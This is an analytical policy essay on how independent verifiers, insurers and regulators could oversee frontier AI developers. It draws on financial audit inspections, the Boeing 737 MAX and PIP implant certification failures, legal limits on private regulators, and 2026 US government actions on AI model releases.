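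AI audits differ from Gujarat's in two important ways. A college with the right instrument can measure the same chimney ten days later and get a comparable number, while much of an AI audit consists of judgment. The comparison therefore works best for narrow questions, such as whether the access log records staff using a model before its test. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign. If only two verifiers were competent to assess biological risk, random assignment would give each about an even chance of getting the same client back every year.

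### Inspecting financial auditors

The United States has run a permanent system of back-checks on financial auditors for more than twenty years. A company listed on an American stock exchange has to hire an outside firm to audit its accounts. Until 2002 the accounting profession largely supervised itself, and the big firms reviewed each other's work.

That arrangement lost its credibility when the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit in 2000 and another $27 million for other work. Weeks after the bankruptcy, a rival firm, Deloitte, completed a review of Andersen's quality controls and passed them. In Hurwicz's circle of guards, being watched is supposed to keep each guard honest, but here it evidently hadn't.

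In 2002, after a second huge accounting fraud, at the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit body that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its budget. The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Inspectors check the working papers from some of a firm's audits to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. Most of the board's funding comes from fees on listed companies and brokers, so it doesn't depend on the audit firms for its income.

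Congress added a safeguard but left the audit market mostly unchanged. Companies still select and pay their auditors, although a committee of independent directors must now do it. As Duflo and colleagues note, three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. The law did restrict the consulting work that auditors can sell to their clients, which reduced what they could gain by being lenient.

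Researchers have found signs that the inspections help. DeFond and Lennox (2011) report that more than 600 small audit firms left the market in the years around the reform and tended to do worse work than those that stayed. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States, because some countries did not let the PCAOB inspect audit firms on their territory. Companies whose auditors were open to inspection received more warnings about financial trouble and weak internal controls. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings announcements after inspections began, which suggests they trusted the reported earnings more.

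None of these studies assigned inspections at random. Countries that kept the inspectors out may have differed in other ways, and the 2002 law changed much else at the same time. Still, the three studies use different methods and point in the same direction.

Inspectors still often find that auditors lacked sufficient evidence for their opinions. This was true of 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. The accounts in these audits weren't necessarily false. Inspectors choose many files because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and changes from year to year may partly reflect which files they chose. A regulator of AI verifiers would do well to publish the results of its random back-checks separately, because only those measure how good the verifiers are on average.

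Back-checks can fail if the firm being checked knows what inspectors will look at. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB employees, and reviewed those files again before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million for this and for cheating on training exams. A firm that knows which files will be inspected also knows that inspectors won't find problems in the rest. A regulator of AI verifiers would have to guard its list of back-checks as carefully as it guards developers' secrets. Leaks are more likely in this field because there are few AI evaluators and they move between government and industry.

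The board's position has been insecure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision. The board's budget for 2026 was about a tenth smaller than the year before, and the SEC gave it a new chair. Under the House bill, a public body would still have overseen the private auditors, but the SEC might not have carried out as many inspections as the board did.

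### Paying verifiers to stay vigilant

The government could try to counter the temptation to hide violations by paying verifiers for each one they find. *Both Eyes Open*, by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han (2023), examines this idea for the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed. The paper uses evolutionary game theory, which simulates a population whose members gradually copy the strategies with the highest payoffs. In the model, AI companies can act safely or cut corners to move faster, and private regulators can invest in good detection methods or save the money.

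Bova and colleagues warn that bounties for catching unsafe behavior can defeat the purpose of the market, because companies learn to adjust their conduct to the regulator they face. Suppose a careful verifier spends $1 million more than a lax one, and the government pays verifiers $3 million for each violation they catch. A developer with the careful verifier follows the rules, so there is no violation to catch. A developer with the lax verifier breaks the rules, but the verifier doesn't notice. Neither verifier earns a bounty, so the lax one comes out $1 million ahead and other verifiers copy it.

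They recommend what they call vigilant incentives. The government pays the verifier unless it finds that the verifier missed unsafe behavior it should have caught. In the same example, the careful verifier now keeps $2 million after its costs. The lax one keeps the full $3 million unless somebody discovers its failure, in which case it gets nothing. The careful verifier earns more on average as long as the chance of discovery is above one in three.

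This makes back-checks necessary again. If a back-check finds the fault 80% of the time, the government has to re-examine about 42% of the audits to have a one-in-three chance of catching a faulty one. A larger payment would lower that share, because the verifier would have more to lose. The FRONTIER Act's strict rule on revoking IVO licenses has a similar aim, but the bill doesn't require the back-checks that would reveal most failures.

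A simulation like this one shows which way an incentive pushes, but the real amounts might be very different. It also relies on many rounds of imitation, while frontier AI has perhaps ten developers and fewer verifiers. A legislature can't wait for bad verifiers to disappear if the first serious miss might be a catastrophe. The warning about bounties still looks sound, because it assumes only that developers can tell a careful verifier from a lax one, as they surely could after the first audit.

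### Insurers in place of verifiers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organization, objects that the main IVO proposals let developers select and pay the organizations that certify them. It would drop these verifiers and instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would examine the developer, price the risk and pay the victims if something went badly wrong.

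Tirole's model contains a version of this idea, in which hidden rewards do no harm if the supervisor bears the whole financial risk and doesn't mind doing so. The supervisor would then bear the losses from any danger it was bribed to overlook. Suppose a policy covers $1 billion of damage, and a lax examination lets the yearly chance of such a disaster rise from 0.1% to 1%. Leniency then costs the insurer an average of $9 million a year, so $2 million of goodwill is not worth it. This incentive works even if no official re-examines the insurer's work.

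Some insurers have done more than collect premiums. Reddy describes on his blog how American nuclear insurers sent their own engineers to inspect plants and recommend improvements, while the industry shared larger losses and the government backed the whole arrangement. A post from LawAI uses fire insurance as an example. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbors, so a homeowner has too little reason to pay for one, but a company that insures the whole street benefits from the protection each such house gives the others. The post's author works for a start-up that insures AI and so has an interest in the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

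Insurance depends on liability, since an insurer has nothing to pay if victims can't sue. Ball's proposal to protect certified developers from lawsuits would therefore weaken the insurance proposal, at least for harm done by people who misuse a model. LawAI argues in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) that liability grows automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which often know the cheapest ones.

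The main objection is that insurers don't have the data to price the risk. They normally rely on records of how often losses occur and how large they are, but no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe. As in a regulatory market, insurers would learn little from a clean record. Even if ten developers went ten years without a disaster, the yearly risk for each could plausibly be 0.1% or 1%. The fair premium for $1 billion of cover is about $1 million a year at 0.1% and $10 million at 1%.

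Insurers have been cautious even about ordinary AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether customers have the controls they claim. It adds that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' precautions, and cyber insurers priced the risk without doing much to reduce it.

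That comparison is somewhat unfair to LawAI's idea. CSIS is concerned with thousands of businesses that use AI, whereas an insurer of frontier developers would have about ten customers and could demand access to their logs before covering them. It could reward good practice without knowing the exact chance of disaster, for instance by charging less to a developer whose models stay locked until they pass their tests. But an insurer that sets prices largely by guesswork may also underprice the risk to win business, and several years without a disaster would make the low price seem like good judgment.

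The insurer's own wealth also limits the incentive. In the earlier example, an insurer with only $100 million can lose no more than that, so the lax examination costs it an average of $0.9 million a year, less than the $2 million of goodwill it would gain. An insurer whose policy stops at $1 billion also has no more reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $1 billion one. A mandate would need a regulator to check that insurers have enough capital, and would have to forbid a developer from meeting it through an insurer it owns. A specialized mutual insurer, owned jointly by the developers, might work better because each would have to help pay for the others' carelessness.

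Outside investors could supply some of the capital. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds to get a license. Investors' money would be held in a separate fund as collateral, and the developer would pay them regular interest. If a defined disaster occurred, they would lose the money. The fund could not go bankrupt when a claim arrived, but investors would need someone to assess each developer's risk, and the developer might well pay for that assessment.

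An insurer might solve that problem by hiring the verifiers itself. This would be better than having the developer pay them, because an insurer loses money when a danger goes unnoticed. But it would still not be a full compliance check. If a developer skipped its biological test and the insurer thought this made a disaster no more likely, the insurer would have no reason to object, and its contract might not allow it to tell anyone.

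## When the upper tier stopped looking: Boeing and the PIP breast implants

A verifier that finds a danger may have no duty to report it. Many of the people who certified the Boeing 737 MAX had no such duty. In October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, another crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which kept pushing the plane's nose down until the pilots lost control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had certified the design in March 2017, but Boeing's own employees had done most of the checking.

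### Company employees who certify for the government

American law lets the FAA delegate certification to qualified people outside government, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the arrangement changed. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, some of whom worked for manufacturers, and each had a contact at the agency. Under a program introduced in 2005 and fully implemented in 2009, the FAA delegates the work to the company, which appoints its own people.

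Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 of these authorized representatives, although they were supposed to act for the FAA. Managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's engineers, partly to reduce how many questions the agency received. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, only 24 of whom were engineers. There were more than 60 representatives for each engineer, and the office had about two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft program.

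The FAA intended to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA was still legally responsible for finding that the plane complied with the rules. Stein and colleagues found public bodies heavily involved at every stage of aviation audits, but their involvement can shrink greatly without any change in the law.

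### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled in some situations. The software moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail that tilts the plane's nose up or down. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speeds and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned it to work at lower speeds and move the stabilizer farther.

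FAA test pilots knew about the redesign because they took part in the flight tests, but they didn't tell other FAA offices. The office overseeing Boeing and the group responsible for pilot training learned of it only after the Lion Air crash. About three hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the training group to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the group agreed. The House committee could not establish whether he knew about the redesign when he made the request.

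Boeing points out that it told the FAA about MCAS by name and sometimes called it new. But in 2013 its employees decided to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because emphasizing that it was new might mean "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative approved this plan.

Several representatives also knew that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". They never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it. In December 2015 another representative asked colleagues whether one failed sensor could set off MCAS. The question never reached the FAA, and one failed sensor did set off MCAS in both crashes.

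The FAA had originally planned to itself approve two safety analyses related to MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted the first and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January it rejected the second because the analysis needed corrections, and at the same time authorized Boeing to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the plane two months later.

Republicans on the committee called the House report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Transportation Department's inspector general described much the same gap in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021). The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification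 process. A compliance check would therefore have found little wrong, so reviewers would have needed to check whether the process was adequate to see that it was too weak.

### Skill, independence and evidence at Boeing

Boeing's engineers had the skill to build a safer system. They had already installed a version of MCAS on an Air Force tanker, where it used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once each time it activated. They also had simulator evidence of the danger. But the representatives lacked independence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

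Even so, some representatives raised concerns, which their colleagues explained away. A rule requiring employees to report unresolved concerns to the FAA might have helped without requiring more courage, because staying silent would have broken it.

The FAA could legally have repeated any of the work it delegated. Its certification process produced 88 papers on particular features of the MAX, but none specifically addressed MCAS. An international panel of aviation regulators, cited in the House report, believed that FAA staff would probably have demanded one if they had known the details of MCAS. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' controls. The agency was short of engineers, but it also didn't know which features most needed their attention.

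Unions representing FAA staff had warned about this a month before the FAA certified the plane. They objected to plans to shift engineers from examining designs in advance to auditing them once the planes were carrying passengers, and said these audits were unlikely to find unsafe features. The department's inspector general had found in 2015 that the FAA's oversight of delegated work often turned up only minor problems, such as paperwork errors.

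A repeat check can also fail if the company influences it. After the crashes, while deciding whether the MAX could fly again, the FAA used a simulator to test how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the tests.

If the FAA had done all the certification itself, it would probably have looked harder at MCAS, and its examiners would have had no career at Boeing to protect. But they would still have needed Boeing's simulator results, and their managers might not have listened to them. According to a former FAA engineer, this happened with the Boeing 787, when managers didn't support an FAA engineer's proposal to enclose the plane's lithium batteries in a steel container to prevent an uncontrolled fire. The managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who decided that no enclosure was necessary. In January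 2013, batteries on two 787s burned or smoked. The FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel container.

In a survey of the FAA's safety staff that ended in early 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff answered, so the true share could be quite different. But the result suggests that capture would still have been a problem if the FAA had employed every certifier itself.

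### The safety record

Defenders of delegation can reply that aviation became very safe while manufacturers did most of the certifying. In August 2018 the FAA said deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. US airlines flew more than ten million flights a year between 2010 and 2018 and had one passenger death. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Regulators in other countries delegate too, because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best.

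This is good evidence that extensive delegation can coexist with very high safety, since more planes would crash if company certifiers routinely approved dangerous designs. But the statistics cover only American airlines, and foreign airlines flew both of the MAX planes that crashed. That is why the FAA's acting head could tell an audience in May 2019, after those crashes had killed 346 people, that there had been one fatality in ten years.

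The record also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, and most flights use designs that have had years of correction, so it is weaker evidence about new features. Boeing developed both the 787 and the MAX under the newer delegation program. Regulators grounded both within a few years of entering service, the 787 because of a battery and the MAX because of a piece of software, neither of which the certifiers had treated as critical to safety.

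### Tighter control, then less

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects to act on the FAA's behalf, and it can impose penalties for interfering with them. Manufacturers must disclose systems that change a plane's flight path without a command from the pilots. For critical design features, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the decision on whether a feature complies. These rules closely match what went wrong with MCAS, so they may be less useful against a different kind of failure.

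Two months later the inspector general made 14 more recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes the inspector general's conclusion that "much work remains".

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing's workers had removed the panel during production and not put back the four bolts that held it. The FAA then limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month and put more inspectors in the factories. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

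This accident is evidence against the view that a single regulator would have caught Boeing's faults. After the 2019 crash, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the MAX's airworthiness certificates, the final approval each finished plane needs before it can fly. The FAA itself had therefore cleared the Alaska Airlines plane. The bolts were missing from a panel behind the cabin wall, and Boeing had no record of removing that panel, so a public inspector at the end of the production line had little chance of finding the mistake.

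The FAA also took over issuing these certificates for the 787 in 2022, because of problems with production quality, and has since returned that authority in stages. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA rend à Boeing l’autorité de certifier la navigabilité* (2026) reports that Boeing began issuing some of them again on 29 September 2025. Boeing and the agency then issued them in alternate weeks. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported comparable findings on production quality whoever issued the certificates. Since 20 July 2026 Boeing has been able to issue them for every MAX and 787. The FAA still inspects and audits production, and says its inspectors will concentrate on earlier stages of manufacturing, where they might have noticed that the bolts were missing.

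The FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternating weeks, which gave the FAA a rough experiment. At around 40 MAX planes a month, it had more than 300 to compare. But Boeing knew whose week it was and that the agency was watching, so the comparison can't show how Boeing will behave when it issues all the certificates. Back-checks on a random sample of planes would help to show that.

Boeing has regained the authority to certify finished planes, which is different from approving a new design. The MCAS failure happened at the design stage, where the 2020 Act still limits what the FAA can delegate. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years.

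### A certifier that never saw the silicone

Boeing's own certifiers had evidence that they did not pass on, whereas the certifier for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, never obtained such evidence. EU law required a notified body to approve PIP's quality system, and PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company.

PIP was supposed to use a medical-grade silicone gel, but it filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its audits in advance, and before the auditors arrived, PIP's employees hid the industrial silicone and prepared records that referred to the approved gel. The auditors examined procedures and documents, which PIP had written to pass the audit, but did not cut open implants from the warehouse and test the gel.

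French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants by then. The company became insolvent, and in 2013 a French court sentenced its founder to four years in prison.

Elisabeth Schmitt, one of the patients, received her implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the discovery (Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. According to the barristers' firm Brick Court Chambers, she argued that the certifier would have seen from PIP's delivery notes and invoices that the company was not using an approved silicone.

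Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 implants in a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, so it needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show that it bought only ten tonnes of approved gel, something else must be in most of the implants. An auditor could discover this without knowing any chemistry. The manufacturer could forge the invoices, but the gel supplier's sales records would then contradict them.

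In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. This rule is weak because a certifier that never reads a manufacturer's business records is unlikely to find such evidence.

The court left claims for compensation to national courts, as Agence Europe's *Court defers to national court to determine liability of notified body* reports. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but an appeal court in Paris found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

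TÜV Rheinland presumably had the skill to test silicone, or could have hired a laboratory. Its independence is harder to judge. PIP chose and paid it, so it had little commercial reason to look harder than the law required, but that doesn't prove it was lenient. It clearly had only the evidence that PIP had prepared.

The public authorities could have repeated the check. German authorities supervised TÜV Rheinland, and French ones could inspect the factory. French inspectors found the wrong silicone when they finally looked for it. But until surgeons reported the ruptures, neither country's officials had a strong reason to doubt the certificate.

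It isn't clear that a single regulator would have done better. If its inspectors had announced their visits and read the same documents, they would have missed the same fraud. In 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP's factory because the company wanted to sell saline implants in America, and sent PIP a warning letter about serious manufacturing failures. That inspection was more effective than TÜV Rheinland's audits, but it concerned a different product and did not expose the industrial silicone.

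### Surprise visits and joint assessments

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced audits at least once every three years, take samples of products and trace the materials in them. The recommendation was not binding. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reports that the 2017 judgment left the industry unsure whether it needed such audits.

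The EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation two months after that judgment. The regulation settled the matter by requiring an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests on samples. It also strengthened supervision of the notified bodies. Experts from the Commission and other member states must examine each candidate jointly with the national authority before a country can designate it, which makes it harder for a single country to approve a lax certifier. National authorities must also review some of each body's past assessments, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat. The stricter criteria contributed to the shortage of notified bodies.

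With only one surprise visit every five years, fraud can go undetected for years. Suppose a manufacturer leaves an illegal material in plain view on four days out of five, and an auditor who sees it recognizes it half the time. Each visit would then have a 40% chance of exposing the fraud, which would last ten years on average, compared with two if visits were yearly. A certifier could check invoices every year at much lower cost than visiting, and the threat of a surprise visit makes it harder to keep the illegal material on site.

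### How far the cases carry over to AI

The two cases apply to different AI proposals. Boeing's representatives were employees, so their experience is more relevant to a developer's internal auditors than to IVOs. A regulator that accepts a developer's own summary of its biological test depends on people in a similar position. PIP's relationship with TÜV Rheinland is more like a developer's relationship with an IVO it chooses and pays. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires notified bodies to audit providers periodically but does not require the audits to be unannounced.

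Changes after a check would be a bigger problem in AI than in aviation. One redesign of MCAS, during several years of certification, left two FAA offices with outdated information about the plane. An AI developer might change a model several times in a month. A law could make a verifier's finding lapse after any such change until someone reviews the change. The rule would need a threshold, such as a set amount of additional training or any new access to the internet, so that small updates don't overwhelm the examiners. Developers would then have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

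The ten-second simulator result suggests a simpler rule, under which developers would also have to report any test result that their own staff consider catastrophic. Suppose a developer's framework requires only a score on a standard set of biology questions, and the model passes. An employee then tries a different approach and gets dangerous instructions out of it in ten minutes. If the employee has to report only what the framework requires, the regulator sees a pass. The rule would be hard to enforce against people who avoid writing down the word "catastrophic", but Boeing recorded its result in an internal document that it updated repeatedly over three years.

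Having few developers to examine doesn't guarantee that officials will look closely, since the FAA had a whole office for Boeing and still failed to do so. It can also make a regulator reluctant to punish a company that the country depends on. But from 2019 the FAA could take over issuing airworthiness certificates from Boeing without stopping deliveries altogether, because its own inspectors could do the work. A regulator that had delegated all its examinations of AI developers couldn't step in this way. ARI's blueprint could preserve that option, because it permanently reserves a share of the examinations for government.

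AI developers release few products, which makes it harder to decide when to trust a developer again. The FAA had hundreds of nearly identical planes to compare, while a frontier developer may release only a few major models a year. Alternating between public and private examiners would produce almost no data on major releases, but it could work for frequent, simple checks, such as whether each internal version passed its tests before staff could use it.

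AI also has a rough equivalent of PIP's invoices in the records of computing power that developers buy or rent. An examiner could compare the total with the training runs and other uses that a developer has declared, and a large gap might reveal a model that nobody had tested. The comparison would be less precise than weighing silicone, because developers also use computing power to serve customers and run thousands of small experiments. But cloud providers and chip suppliers keep their own records, which the developer can't alter before an audit.

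## Who has the last word: legal authority, political pressure and disagreement between tiers

An examiner who finds a gap in a developer's computing records still has to get someone to act on it, and the developer will probably offer an innocent explanation. The law has to specify whether the model stays in use while they argue.

### When a verifier and a developer disagree

Suppose an IVO concludes that a filter meant to block dangerous biology questions is inadequate. The developer replies that the IVO's test was unrealistic, and the regulator hasn't examined the filter. Under one rule, the strictest finding binds, so the model stays off until the developer fixes the filter or convinces the IVO. Under another, the regulator decides. Under a third, the IVO can publish its finding, but the developer decides.

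To compare the effects, suppose 20 such disputes arise and the IVO is right in eight of them. A repair takes 60 days, during which the model is off, and so does convincing an IVO that it was wrong. The regulator takes 30 days to decide. It wrongly clears one of the eight inadequate filters and wrongly condemns one of the 12 sound ones. If the IVO can only publish, developers start to repair half of the inadequate filters after 30 days and ignore the rest. The table gives totals for the first year of all 20 disputes.

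| Rule | Days a model runs with an inadequate filter | Days a model with a sound filter is off |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest finding binds | 0 | 720 |
| Regulator decides, model stays on meanwhile | 575 | 60 |
| Regulator decides, model is off meanwhile | 335 | 420 |
| IVO only publishes its finding | 1,580 | 0 |

Letting the strictest finding bind, rather than leaving the model on while the regulator decides, avoids 575 days of danger but adds 660 days of needless delay. It does less harm overall if a day of danger is at least 1.15 times as harmful as a day of needless delay. That is plausible for a filter against biological weapons, but not for one that blocks rude answers. If the regulator took 90 days to decide, as England's building regulator easily might, the 575 days of danger would become 995.

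The strictest rule could also make IVOs hesitate to raise concerns they are unsure about, because an objection would switch off their client's main product. Developers that choose their own IVO will avoid strict ones for the same reason. The rule therefore works better when the government assigns IVOs.

ARI wants development or deployment to halt while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. Developers would have to write the conditions for stopping into their own frameworks, so a halt would enforce a promise they had already published. The government would settle disagreements between examiners, but the blueprint sets no deadline for resolving a dispute, so a slow regulator could delay a sound model for months. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would learn of the dispute within about a month, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order if the danger were imminent.

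The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is weaker than a publication rule. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that the companies don't have to publish their audit results. They agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and their board committees are due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. If an auditor and a company's safety team disagree, the company's directors will make the final decision.

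### What a private body may decide in the United States

If an IVO's finding could force a company to switch off a model, a private organization would be using government power over a company that hadn't agreed to it. The US Constitution limits how far Congress can allow that. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, examines these limits using the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates securities brokers under the SEC's supervision. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and punishes those that break the rules. Most brokers can't stay in business without belonging to it, so expulsion can force a company to close.

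Some AI developers and legislators want a body like FINRA for AI. The Cato Institute warns against giving one private organization all of FINRA's functions and would divide them according to how coercive each one is toward the developer.

| Function | Example | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setting | Designing a better test for biological risk | Competing private bodies, above a minimum that the government sets |
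| Inspection | Running the test and auditing the records | Private bodies, but a federal agency would compel disclosure or promptly review a private demand for it |
| Adjudication | Deciding whether the filter is good enough | A mixed public and private body could issue a provisional certificate or recommend repairs, under published criteria |
| Punishment | Stopping a release or excluding a developer from the market | A federal agency, or a private body whose decision takes effect only after prompt agency review |

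A recent case supports the last row. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage, through an expedited procedure. Alpine argued in court that FINRA was unconstitutional, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling it before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court explained that expulsion differs from other penalties because the company must close and a later review can't undo the damage (Notice & Comment, a legal blog, summarizes the reasoning).

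The ruling was narrow. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) notes that the majority didn't decide whether the constitution requires the government to appoint FINRA's officers. A dissenting judge would have gone further, objecting that the SEC doesn't control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first rulings, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) says this leaves FINRA's structure intact but open to future challenges. The trial judge has since held that FINRA is a private entity and dismissed Alpine's whole complaint, AltsWire reports.

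For now, a private body can apparently inspect companies and rule on their conduct first, provided a public agency reviews the most drastic penalties before they take effect. A private order to switch off a model for 30 days is a less clear case. For a large developer, which would survive the delay, the order looks more like a fine than an expulsion. But a startup with a single product might go out of business, and its lawyers would cite Alpine to argue that a public agency must review the order first.

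Public review takes away some of the speed that justified using a private body, because each approval and appeal takes time. The Cato Institute traces this through the history of securities regulation. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman wanted the stock exchanges to lead, while the government held its power in reserve, like a shotgun "behind the door". In 1975, after the exchanges had disappointed Congress, the SEC gained more power to review and change their rules, and self-regulation gradually became more like federal regulation. To limit delays in AI, the Cato Institute suggests fixed deadlines for agency review, temporary safeguards that might let a developer deploy a model during an appeal, and a designated federal court.

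It also proposes several specialized private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already has expertise in its subject, such as the federal cybersecurity agency or the health department. CAISI, the government's AI testing center, would set minimum standards for all of them. Relying on existing agencies is sensible for cyberattacks and biology, but none specializes in AI systems that escape their developers' control. Developers might also try to move a model under the most lenient body. Because of both problems, much would depend on CAISI.

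### Pressure on a single authority

The recent history of CAISI, which is not a regulator, illustrates how politicians can weaken a body that has no close substitute. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and is still part of the Commerce Department. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. In April its new director lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the center has had only an acting director since.

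CAISSI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings to suit the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money and attention. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but outsiders can hardly check without the reports.

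A government can also use its authority forcefully without explaining how it makes decisions. ARI's blueprint claims that the Trump administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", but gives no source. Two cases that predate the blueprint are well documented.

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the president's executive order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its Fable and Mythos models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

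The letter cited legal grounds for the controls, but Anthropic said the letter didn't specify the security concern, the Associated Press reports in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers on a way around Fable's safeguards. A person close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that an administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

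People close to the matter told The Irish Times that agencies in the same department had tested Fable and approved its launch only days earlier. Agencies within a single authority can therefore disagree, and here the stricter view won. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the paper that nobody can fully fix such flaws and that rival models probably have them too. If so, a standard that allowed no such flaws would bar every leading model, yet the order applied only to Anthropic's.

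On 26 June the department let Anthropic offer Mythos to some trusted partners. Four days later Anthropic announced the return of Fable, and the Commerce Secretary said the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

In the other case, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to partners that the government had approved. This was the first such request before a model's release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI launched the limited version on 26 June, and the administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. A White House official told Quartz (2026) that the government doesn't approve releases and that companies decide the timing.

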